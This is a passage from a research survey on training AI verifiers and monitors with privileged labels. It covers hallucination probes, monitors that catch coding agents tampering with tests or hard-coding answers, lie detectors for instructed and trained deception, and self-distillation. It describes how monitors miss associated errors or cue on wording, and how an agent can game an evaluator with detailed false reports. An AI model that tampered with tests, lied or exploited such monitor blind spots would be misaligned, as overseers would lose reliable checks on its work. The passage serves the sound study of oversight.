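Verifiers trained on these pairs chose better answers to logic problems. When they chose from eight answers, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model. Publicly available verifiers trained on maths data came close, at 57.5% and 61.0%. Transfer to mathematics was weak. The Llama model's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2, a large gain from a very low starting point. The errors come from a fixed set of templates, so this method has the same coverage problem as CriticGPT, with a narrower range of errors.

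### Which labels a verifier can reproduce

A verifier is most likely to succeed when the label depends only on the text it is given. That text determines whether one step follows from earlier ones. It also determines whether a planted error is present, provided that the task makes clear what the code or argument should do. The verifier then lacks only computation, so a more capable one should need the answer key less.

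Chi and Wang gave 100 of their synthetic solutions to three general-purpose models, which had no key and no training on this kind of data. GPT-4o found the first wrong step in 16.0% of them, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. All three were given the same solutions, so the improvement came entirely from the models.

In practice, evaluators sometimes can't work out labels of this kind from the information they have. The CriticGPT researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, and critiques did not significantly help them. The passing solutions had taken many attempts to produce, whereas the critic had one attempt at each critique. The code probably contained all the evidence needed, but the critic couldn't use it.

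A verifier can learn to reproduce labels from continuations, because the chance of reaching the right answer depends on the text so far. But it then learns to predict success, so the better it matches its labels, the more likely it is to accept a wrong step that leads to the right answer. High agreement with held-out labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal this problem. Human marks on individual steps showed that the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels missed 96% of such errors.

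In the login case, the failure that the hidden tests found could serve as a planted bug for an evaluator that read the agent's code and a clear statement of the problem. Training on the test results could teach that evaluator to find similar failures. An evaluator that read only the report would still lack the information needed to find them.

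## Monitors trained on labels from web search, hidden tests and known instructions

A monitor attached to the login agent can read the agent's activations as well as its report. If the agent reports an unfinished repair as done, its activations may differ from when it reports truthfully, even if the wording is the same.

A *trace* is anything in the monitored model's internal activity that reveals the fact the overseer looked up, or that the model doesn't know it. A trace can come from facts the model's weights store from training, or from something the model read that the monitor can't see, such as a private instruction. A probe may then be able to recover information that the text lacks. But a model can't hold a trace of something it has no evidence about. If all the agent's evidence suggests that its repair works, but a hidden test fails on an unusual password, the agent's activations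 may look the same as if the test had passed.

### Labels from web search

When a model writes that an obscure chemist was born in 1871, it may process the date differently depending on whether the date comes from its training data or is made up. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect this difference.

The researchers started with more than 20,000 prompts asking for long, detailed answers on topics such as famous people, published research and court cases. After a language model answered, Claude 4 Sonnet picked out each name, date, citation or similar item, searched the web for evidence, and marked the item as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as fabricated. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from each token's activations at a layer near the end of the network (a token is a word or part of a word).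 An item's score is the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in only part of the item, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". The trained probe runs while the model writes, without web search.

The results are given as *AUC* (also called AUROC). Here, AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random fabricated item higher than a random supported one, so guessing gives 0.5.

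The main comparison is with *semantic entropy*, which needs no outside facts. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, summed over the groups c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten samples all give 1871, H is 0. If they split five, three and two between three dates, H is about 1.5 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that the researchers trained inside the model along with the probe.

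| What the model wrote | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. The better probe catches 72% of the fabricated items in long factual answers when its threshold is set to flag 10% of the supported ones. In a text with 900 supported items and 100 fabricated ones, it would flag 90 supported items and 72 fabricated ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Obeso and colleagues also had a system stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score got too high. To reduce false answers by a useful amount, it had to give up about half of its correct ones.

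The labels have errors too. A human who checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them, with a margin of error of about 10 points because the sample was small. In a larger check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The same procedure labelled the test data, so random labelling errors would make the probes look worse than they are. Other errors could make the probes look better, such as when a real person is too obscure for the search to find and Claude marks the name as fabricated. The model may not recognise the name either, in which case the probe flags it and this counts as a correct detection.

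The maths result suggests that the probes learned something broader than spotting invented names, since the solutions contain few names. The maths result varies by model, though, and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, semantic entropy did about as well as the linear probe (0.85 against 0.84).

Probes also worked on text written by other models. The probe's own model reads the text, and the probe is applied to that model's activations. AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's writing. The reading model has no record of how the writing model arrived at a claim, so the probe is probably detecting whether the reading model recognises the claim. This would also explain why every probe did worse on text from larger models, which may state true facts that the reading model never learned.

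Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long answers, no matter how many trivia answers they were trained on. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. The larger gap is inconvenient because trivia can be labeled with just an answer key, while long answers need a web search for every item.

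In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a small neural network probe on Obeso and colleagues' labels and report an AUC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a linear probe. But their AUC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures, so the gain needs confirming.

### Errors that look like knowledge

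If a probe detects whether a claim is familiar to a model, it should miss false claims that are also familiar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, two names that often appear together in training data. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct, and also to say wrongly that he was born there.

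They had two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, complete 12,293 factual sentences, then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the sentence's subject. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and recorded how far the predicted answer shifted. They called an error an *associated* hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise, as when a model names a birthplace for someone it has no information about.

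Probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUCs were only 0.58 to 0.69, because the model's activations were too similar to those for correct answers. The training data doesn't explain the difference, since each probe was trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of the kind it would face in the test. The labels don't explain it either, since anyone can look up facts such as Obama's birthplace. The model's confidence didn't help, with an AUC of 0.49.

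Associated errors are also more common for popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of the model's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly a third of all errors. A developer who tests a probe mostly on obscure subjects would therefore overestimate how well it works on popular ones. The study covers only single facts and fairly small models.

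Measuring how much probability the model gave its own words can work as well as a probe on short answers. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 500 trivia questions in *Detection Without Correction*. The probability measure beat the probe in all five of their models with at least 410 million parameters, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.67 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Obeso and colleagues' results partly agree. On trivia, the entropy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's next-word predictions scored 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92, but the probe did better on their 70-billion-parameter model and on long answers from both models. A probe can also give a warning before the model writes its first word, although its AUC at that point was only 0.63 for the Qwen model.

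### Benchmarks that wording can solve

Some high scores in this field have little to do with traces. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of examples. Four of them put a correct answer and a false one into the model's prompt, and the two often differ in style. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording scored 0.98 without using the model's activations. One of the paper's own probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

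The warning applies to some recent results. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report an AUC of 0.952 for simple probes on paired true and false examples, some of which come from HaluEval and another of the four collections. They limit their conclusions to that controlled setting. They also checked that answer length couldn't explain the result, but answers of the same length can still differ in wording.

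In the other two collections, models had written the answers. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, probes trained on labels of correctness reached 0.91. Wording alone reached 0.77, so some of that score may come from style. *Semantic entropy probes* did much worse, at 0.62 and 0.67 in two versions. They learn to predict semantic entropy from activations, without sampling many answers. Their labels are based on the model's consistency, so a false answer that the model gives every time gets the same label as a true answer it gives every time, while an overseer with outside information would label the two differently.

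The remaining collection, RAGTruth, consists of answers based on supplied documents. The probes trained on correctness did no better there than guessing, but a larger study found that activations do contain information about whether an answer goes beyond its source. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model read the documents, question and answer, and trained a linear probe on that model's activations. With 15,090 human-labelled answers, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.89 across four reading models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only about 400 training answers, and one of their probes had 49,164 inputs, so it could easily have memorised the answers.

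Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the same four reading models directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. The AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, far below the probes', even though both methods used the same models and text. The models had access to the documents, so no information was missing. Training on labels let the probes use results that the models had computed but didn't express in their replies.

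### Cheating on tests

Hidden tests can supply labels for a monitor that watches coding agents for cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model could see some tests and, in part of the data, could edit them. Its instructions encouraged shortcuts, because under neutral instructions it took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. A judge model checked the final files and the results of running them for signs of cheating, such as altered tests or answers copied into the code. The monitors had neither the judge's verdicts nor the hidden tests.

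Jiang and colleagues compared a label that marks every attempt to cheat with one that marks only successful cheating, where the code passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. If the login agent deletes a failing test but another test still catches the bug, the attempt counts as cheating under the first label. Under the second, it counts as a negative example, along with honest work.

Among monitors that didn't need an extra run of the language model, the best one trained on attempts had an AUC of 0.997 when it compared attempts at the same problem. It read both activations and the final files, while a simple classifier that read only the files scored 0.985. Most kinds of cheating are visible in the files to anyone who knows what to look for, so a monitor needs little from a trace on this task. The activations were more useful for detecting cheating early, since a monitor that used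 them alone scored 0.949 when the agent had written three quarters of its last response.

Success is harder to infer from the files because it depends on the hidden tests. Among attempts with editable tests, two activation monitors trained on the success label detected successful cheating with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.99, while the classifier that read only the files scored 0.83. This suggests that the agent's activations contain information about whether a shortcut will work, but the evidence is weak because the test set had only 333 successes, 80% of them from three problems.

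Monitors trained on whether cheating succeeded were bad at recognising attempts to cheat. Their AUCs ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, where a value below 0.5 means that a monitor tends to rate cheating as less suspicious than honest work. The success label would count about seven in eight of the test set's 2,478 attempts as negatives. A monitor trained on such labels can learn to treat signs of clumsy cheating as evidence of honest work. The effect was much smaller when the agent couldn't edit the tests.

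Hidden tests alone would make even worse labels. Honest code can contain a bug that only a hidden test finds, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of cheating. Hidden tests can also miss cheating, as in three cases in *EvilGenie* (2025) where a coding agent exploited a badly chosen set of tests and passed both the visible and the hidden ones without solving the general problem. In others, an agent copied in expected answers and still failed the visible tests.

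Jiang and colleagues' monitors transferred unevenly to new kinds of cheating. Monitors trained without examples of shortcuts in the solution file still detected them with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC was 0.76 to 0.82 for test tampering when that was left out of training. In a different programming environment, one activation monitor scored 0.92 and another scored 0.63. Jiang and colleagues had selected the weaker monitor's design because it did best on held-out parts of the original training data.

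### Lie detectors and the instruction to lie

Researchers in this area usually count a model as lying when it says something it believes is false. Those who label replies by the instruction they gave the model also check that it answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie. The overseer then knows both what the model believes and what it was trying to do.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes probes trained this way on four models. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe gets the question, the reply and a summary of the model's activations, but not the instruction. With the most data and the fullest access, the probes' AUC averaged 0.99 on this kind of lie and 0.67 on others. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in one of the other settings, where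 the model changes its answer under pressure.

Beyond about 560 training conversations, more data kept raising AUC for the familiar kind of lie but slightly lowered it for the new kinds. The paper suggests that the probes were partly detecting the instruction to deceive. The model has read that instruction, so its activations can hold a trace of it, and the instruction predicts the label very well. On Llama, the drop was smallest for a game in which the model's instructions can also tell it to lie. A probe that detects the instruction recovers what the overseer knew, but it won't help detect lies the model wasn't told to tell.

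Probes can also respond to wording rather than deception. In one set of conversations, a model lies by saying it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question when earlier tests show that it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard probe trained on instructed lies had an AUC of 0.12 on this set for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The model wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." in 78 of the lies and 112 of the honest replies.

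Al Zami and colleagues looked for a trace of the knowledge instead. They put 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer into the same template, and wrote the same denials as the reply to each. Subtracting the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones gives a direction d, and the score of a new reply with activations h is

s = h·d / ‖d‖

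A high score suggests that the model knows something it claims not to know. The score separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, which may explain part of the success.

A still harder test is a model that lies because of its training, without a visible instruction to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made 13 such models. One kind, for example, acts on a belief that the user is a woman but denies having any information about the user's gender. Labeling these models' false statements as lies is also difficult, because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief at all. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most earlier models of this type believed the opposite of what they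 said, so they kept only conversations in which their own models' written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

They compared detectors by balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed lies | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

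A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the selection of conversations favoured it. The change from instructions to training doesn't explain every failure in the table, because the first two detectors also did badly when Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to hide what it believed about the user's gender. The third still scored 0.85 on that test, so training probably did cause its drop.

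Across 31 models, all the detectors were better at catching instructed lies in more capable models. Nobody has shown this for lies that come from training.

A probe whose scores help separate lies from honest replies still needs a threshold, and a threshold set on one kind of data may not work on another. The probe trained on lies a model was instructed to tell had an AUC of 0.75 on lies a model was trained to tell, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. They also found a mistake in the code Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used to set this threshold in an earlier study. That study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies, but the corrected figure is 73.2%.

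## Copying a teacher who has seen the rubric or the solution

The verifiers and monitors described so far mostly return a score or a short verdict. A generative reward model first writes out criteria and comparisons, and a judge with tools can open files, run code or search the web before deciding. A developer can train these steps too, by having the judge copy a teacher that has seen the rubric or the solution. The teacher's verdicts will usually be right, but it can reach them without investigating.

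### A teacher who never has to search

The *imitation gap* is the loss a student suffers by copying a teacher who acts on information the student lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a corridor. An agent starts in the middle, and the goal is at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, but the student can see only a short distance. The teacher walks left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half. A student that copies them as well as possible therefore steps left or right at random until an end comes into view.

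A sensible searcher would walk to one end and turn round if the goal wasn't there. Suppose each end is ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead. The teacher needs 10 steps to reach the goal. On average, the sensible searcher needs 19 and the copying student needs 91, because the copying student walks at random until it can see an end, which takes 81 steps on average.

Weihs and colleagues prove that a student copying a teacher can at best learn the average of the teacher's actions across situations the student can't tell apart. An evaluator that can only give a score can do no better than such an average. A student that can move can do better by going to get the missing information, but the teacher never demonstrates this.

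Further training may not correct what the student learned by copying. In another of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The student learns to pick one of those three at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and never learns to try the code. If the developer then switches to training by reward alone, the student has to unlearn this habit and find the code by chance.

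Their remedy is to copy the teacher only where the student can. In each situation, training minimises

w × (error against the teacher's action) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss)

The method sets w by training an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's action from what the student sees. In the middle of the corridor, this model can only assign 50% each to left and right, so w is small and the student learns from reward. Once the student can see an end, the auxiliary model matches the teacher, so w is close to 1 and the student mostly imitates the teacher. Across 13 tasks, including navigation in simulated homes, this method did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and standard combinations of the two.

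A judge that investigates is in the same position as the student. In the login case, a teacher with the hidden test results would immediately mark the report false. A judge trained to copy that teacher would learn to give verdicts without running the agent's code, even if it had the tools to run it. In principle, the developer could apply the same remedy by rewarding the judge whenever its verdict matches the label.

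### Vision models that stop zooming

In *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images learns from a frozen copy of itself. The student sees the whole image, while the teacher sees an enlarged crop of the part that matters. That part typically fills 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Enlarging it raises the model's accuracy before this training from 50.6% to 77.2%. The student could produce the same view, because the crop comes from its own image and it has a zoom tool.

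Dai and colleagues tested students from four published methods of this kind, all with 4 billion parameters, along with their own method, LEAP.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions on which it zooms | "Yes" to false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.5% | 100% | 35.1% |
| Vision-OPD | 76.8% | 49.7% | 52.5% |
| VAD | 79.1% | 58.7% | 61.0% |
| OPD-Aha | 80.5% | 22.8% | 49.2% |
| OPD-V | 77.4% | 7.1% | 62.8% |
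| LEAP | 82.2% | 87.3% | 45.3% |

The four published methods all improved accuracy, but their students zoomed much less and agreed with false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the untrained model. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both changes. A judge with the same bias toward agreement would pass false reports. Access to the zoom tool raised the untrained model's accuracy by 9.5 points but lowered that of the four students by 2 to 7 points.

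LEAP still trains the student to copy the crop teacher's answers, but it trains the search separately. The student earns a reward when the region it zooms into overlaps the region the teacher's crop came from. Training also makes zooming more likely on questions that the student gets wrong when it answers directly. On one benchmark, the student was 69.6% accurate when it chose the region itself, about the same as when it was given the correct region. It still agreed with false claims 10 points more often than the untrained model.

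When Dai and colleagues rewarded the student for correct answers instead of for overlap with the right region, 54% of the correct answers it gave after zooming came from views that missed the evidence, compared with 18% under the overlap reward. The student could still see the whole image, so it could answer correctly without using the zoomed view. A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts could likewise learn to run tools and ignore their output. A developer with hidden tests might do better by rewarding the judge for examining the function in which a test failed.

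### Rescoring the student's own words

The vision methods are forms of *on-policy self-distillation*, which became popular in 2026. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe how it works for a maths problem:

1. The student writes a solution from the problem alone.
2. A copy of the same model receives the problem, the privileged text and the student's solution. It writes nothing. At each position in the solution, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
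3. Training compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same position and moves the student's towards them.

In the most common version, training pushes each token up or down in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. Suppose the student has finished a line of algebra and gives "So" a probability of 60% and "Wait" 30%. The teacher, a copy of the student that has read the solution, gives them 85% and 5%. Training then makes the student more likely to write "So" and less likely to write "Wait" in similar places.

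Unlike in generalised distillation, the teacher here is the student's own model, and it scores text that the student wrote. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, at every token, without a larger model. Reinforcement learning with an answer key gives only one reward for the whole solution. It also gives a model nothing to learn from if the model never succeeds, as *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation* points out, whereas the same model might succeed with a hint. Self-distillation assumes that the model can make good use of the hint, which isn't always true.

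### A reward model trained with reference rubrics

Chen and colleagues applied the idea directly to an evaluator, STEP-GRM, which compares two responses to a request. It writes a list of criteria, decides which response is better on each one or calls a tie, and picks an overall winner. If training rewards the model only for picking the right winner, it can choose by length or style and write the comparisons to fit its choice.

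STEP-GRM therefore has two extra training signals. The first comes from rereading each evaluation with a reference rubric in view. Each token gets the weight

σ(5Δ), where Δ = log(probability with the rubric) − log(probability without it)

A token that the rubric makes twice as likely has a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as likely has 0.03, so training concentrates on the choices that the rubric supports. The second signal rewards STEP-GRM for agreeing with a separate small judge, which assesses one criterion at a time without seeing the overall winner.

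Chen and colleagues tested the resulting model on response pairs that people had compared and commented on. *Final accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the model picks the same winner as the human reference. *Process consistency* measures how closely the model's criteria match those in the human comments in meaning. *Local accuracy* is the share of matching criteria on which the model decides correctly. A language model turned the comments into reference evaluations and calculated process consistency and local accuracy, so both measures depend partly on its judgement.

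| Training | Final accuracy | Process consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the right winner only | 74.9% | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Winner and rubric | 75.6% | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Winner and separate judge | 76.2% | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| All three signals | 76.7% | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding the model only for picking the right winner improved final accuracy by about two points but made both process measures worse, meaning the reasons it gave became less reliable. A developer who read those reasons to decide whether to trust a verdict would have been worse off after training.

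Removing the rubric signal from the full system lowered final accuracy by only half a point, from 76.7% to 76.2%, which could easily be chance. Process consistency fell much further, from 35.3 to 28.8. Adding the rubric signal to the reward for picking the right winner raised consistency from 27.4 to 32.5. So the rubric mainly taught the model what to look at, an improvement that final accuracy alone would hardly have shown.

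This is a favourable case for privileged information. A much larger model wrote the evaluations in the training data after reading the same requests and responses that STEP-GRM reads. A capable reader can work out a good rubric from a visible request, so the student mostly lacked computation rather than information. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the rubric relied on facts that neither response reveals, and it covers only two model sizes from one family.

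### Gains for agents, losses for long reasoning

Most self-distillation experiments train models to solve problems rather than judge solutions, so they are evidence about judges only by analogy. However, a judge that reasons at length or uses tools has to do much of the same work as a model solving a problem.

The best results are on agent tasks. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected successful runs by a strong agent and showed the teacher the agent's actions but not its reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 23.6% of travel-planning tasks before training, 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 37.5% after training that included self-distillation. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, it completed 3.4%, 23.9% and 27.3%. A related method, which also trains the teacher and keeps its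 behavior close to the student's, reached up to 44.1% on travel planning and 31.1% on the shop tasks. On a Llama model that had already learned from the strong agent's runs, self-distillation made little difference to travel planning and slightly lowered the shop score.

This experiment may have gone well for two reasons. First, training also rewarded the student for completing tasks, so the student didn't learn from copying alone. Second, the privileged text was a record of an agent that had started without the answer. In it, the agent looked up a customer's number by email address and then used the number to find the order. Unlike the crop in the vision experiments, which gave only the result of a search, these records included the steps of the search. For a judge, the equivalent would be to show the teacher a good investigation instead of the verdict.

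The clearest losses occur in *thinking models*, which write long reasoning before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of these models with a teacher that had read the full solution to each maths problem. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five, by 1% to 17% of its starting value. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%.

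A further comparison shows that the teacher's access to the solution caused at least part of the harm. When the smallest model learned from a larger teacher that saw only the problem, its accuracy rose to 39.2%. When the same teacher also saw the solution, the model's accuracy fell to 35.0%. The losses appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they had learned to be brief. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution.

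### Does the privileged text do the work?

Even when a student improves, the privileged text may not be the reason. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) varied what the teacher read, while the student always saw only the problem. The table gives average accuracy on competition maths for five models, with training on solutions of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens.

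| What the teacher read | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Full solution | 50.5% | 48.6% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| Correct answer only | 45.9% | 44.6% |

Giving the teacher an unrelated solution worked better than giving it the correct answer, although neither beat leaving the models alone. In a separate test, it hardly mattered whether the teacher's answers were correct. A small Qwen model went from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, and to 40.8% and 42.2% with two sets of wrong ones. If wrong answers work as well as correct ones, the student can't be learning the facts in them.

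One explanation is that training brings out an ability the model already has. Some models can answer either directly or after thinking, and a common set-up has the thinking version score solutions that the student wrote without thinking. Li and colleagues found that this raised the average accuracy of three Qwen models from 53.5% to 56.2% when the thinking version saw a reference solution, and to 55.4% when it did not. About 70% of the gain therefore did not depend on seeing the reference solution.

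Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with tighter controls in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They wrote six kinds of reference for each problem, from the bare answer to a complete record of the reasoning, all ending in the same answer. Without any reference, a small Qwen model gained 1.8 points on new problems of the same kind. The best reference, a polished solution, added another 1.3 points, but that wasn't statistically significant after allowing for six comparisons. The gains were largest on problems the model had never solved directly but already solved 62% of the time with thinking on. For a second model, the complete reasoning added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version of that model was worse than before.

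A teacher with the solution may also give poor advice about an attempt that has gone wrong. The solution describes one good approach, which may be little help if the attempt has taken a different one. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) took about 150 unfinished attempts that contained an error and compared continuations chosen with and without the reference solution. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the solution raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1%. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it made no reliable difference.

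Students can score higher when their teacher has seen hints than when it has seen the final answer. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the part of a teacher's advantage that comes from ability, which a student can learn, from the part that comes from information, which a student can only mimic. According to Robert and Qader, the paper compared several kinds of privileged text with a larger model as teacher. On a Chinese exam benchmark, students scored 63.0 with no privileged text, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints.

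Robert and Qader propose a rule from robotics that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use. They rank the bare answer as the riskiest kind and rubrics among the safer ones, but warn that the evidence for the full ranking is incomplete. STEP-GRM's results fit the rule, although its ablations don't include a teacher that reads an unrelated rubric, so some of the improvement in its criteria might come from learning what reference rubrics generally look like.

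### Training away doubt

A model that has the solution has little reason to write "wait" or "maybe". *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counted how often a thinking model used ten such words in its answers to hard maths problems. The model used them 182.5 times per answer without help and 8.8 times after reading a full solution. Part of the drop came from the answers being much shorter with the solution, but the rate also fell, from about 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens.

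Copying these confident answers made the model much less accurate. Kim and colleagues trained the same model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without the solution in view. Accuracy on a 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided answers and to 20.2% with the aided ones. The aided answers were about a sixth as long, so accuracy may have dropped because the model learned to stop early as well as to express less doubt.

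Another experiment removed expressions of doubt without using a solution. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) instructed two models to reason without expressing uncertainty, then trained each on 800 of its own correct answers. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. This supports the idea that expressing uncertainty helps a model answer correctly, perhaps by prompting it to check a step or try another approach.

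Kaur and colleagues found the same pressure in the training signal. They counted "forks", positions where the teacher gives every possible next token a probability below 25%. In one thinking model's solutions, about 8% of positions were forks when the teacher saw only the problem, and under 4% were forks when it had the full solution. Where the student had started to reconsider, the training signal favored further reconsidering if the teacher lacked the solution, but disfavored it if the teacher had the solution.

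Some evidence suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that privileged teachers discouraged words of correction both in the set-up where students improved and in the one where they got worse. Relaxing the training pressure on those words barely changed the student's use of them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students of a teacher with the full solution wrote answers 12% to 13% longer than before, so learning to be brief can't explain their losses.

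Losing doubt may also be harmless on familiar problems. Kim and colleagues note that self-distillation shortens answers in chemistry too, but improves accuracy there. They suggest that the chemistry problems cover a narrow range, so a confident routine works, while maths tests contain problems unlike those in training. A judge for one fixed type of report might be closer to the chemistry case, while a judge that must assess whatever a new agent produces is closer to the maths case.

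Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether STEP-GRM expressed doubt less often after training. Its weighting may offer some protection, since it gives little weight to words that the rubric makes less likely instead of lowering their probability. The vision study comes closest to testing this directly. Dai and colleagues masked the part of an image that a question was about, so a cautious model would decline to answer. LEAP, which they had designed to look for evidence, declined 35.5 percentage points less often than the model it started from.

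## How a missing variable becomes a blind spot

An overconfident judge makes some mistakes on any set of answers. It may make many more once another model trains on its scores, because that model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. When the judge learned from privileged labels, the argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. The labels depend on z, such as the results of hidden tests.
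2. The evaluator can't recover z from what it sees.
3. It therefore scores by visible cues that went with good labels in training, such as a detailed report.
4. The model under evaluation can change those cues without changing the truth.
5. Training, or selection among several attempts, rewards it for doing so.

If all five hold, errors concentrate among the highest scores, which are the ones developers act on. This happens even if every label is correct and the agent doesn't intend to deceive. An agent that varied its style at random would still drift towards the style that scores higher.

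### The login reports after training

Suppose an agent trains on scores from the evaluator that judges login reports by style, which gives detailed reports 0.8 and terse ones 0.4. The agent learns to write every report in detail, but its repairs get no better or worse.

| Per 1,000 reports | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed reports | 500 | 1,000 |
| True reports | 600 | 600 |
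| Mean score | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| False reports scoring above 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| True reports scoring below 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The 500 reports that would once have been terse now score 0.8, though only 40% of them are true. An evaluator that ignored the reports and gave every one 0.6 would have a squared error of 0.24, which is now lower than this evaluator's.

A developer who tested the evaluator on held-out old reports would see none of this. On those reports, the evaluator still has a squared error of 0.20 and perfect calibration, and a larger test set would give the same results. These figures are correct for the agent that wrote the old reports, but training has since lowered the share of detailed reports that are true from 80% to 60%.

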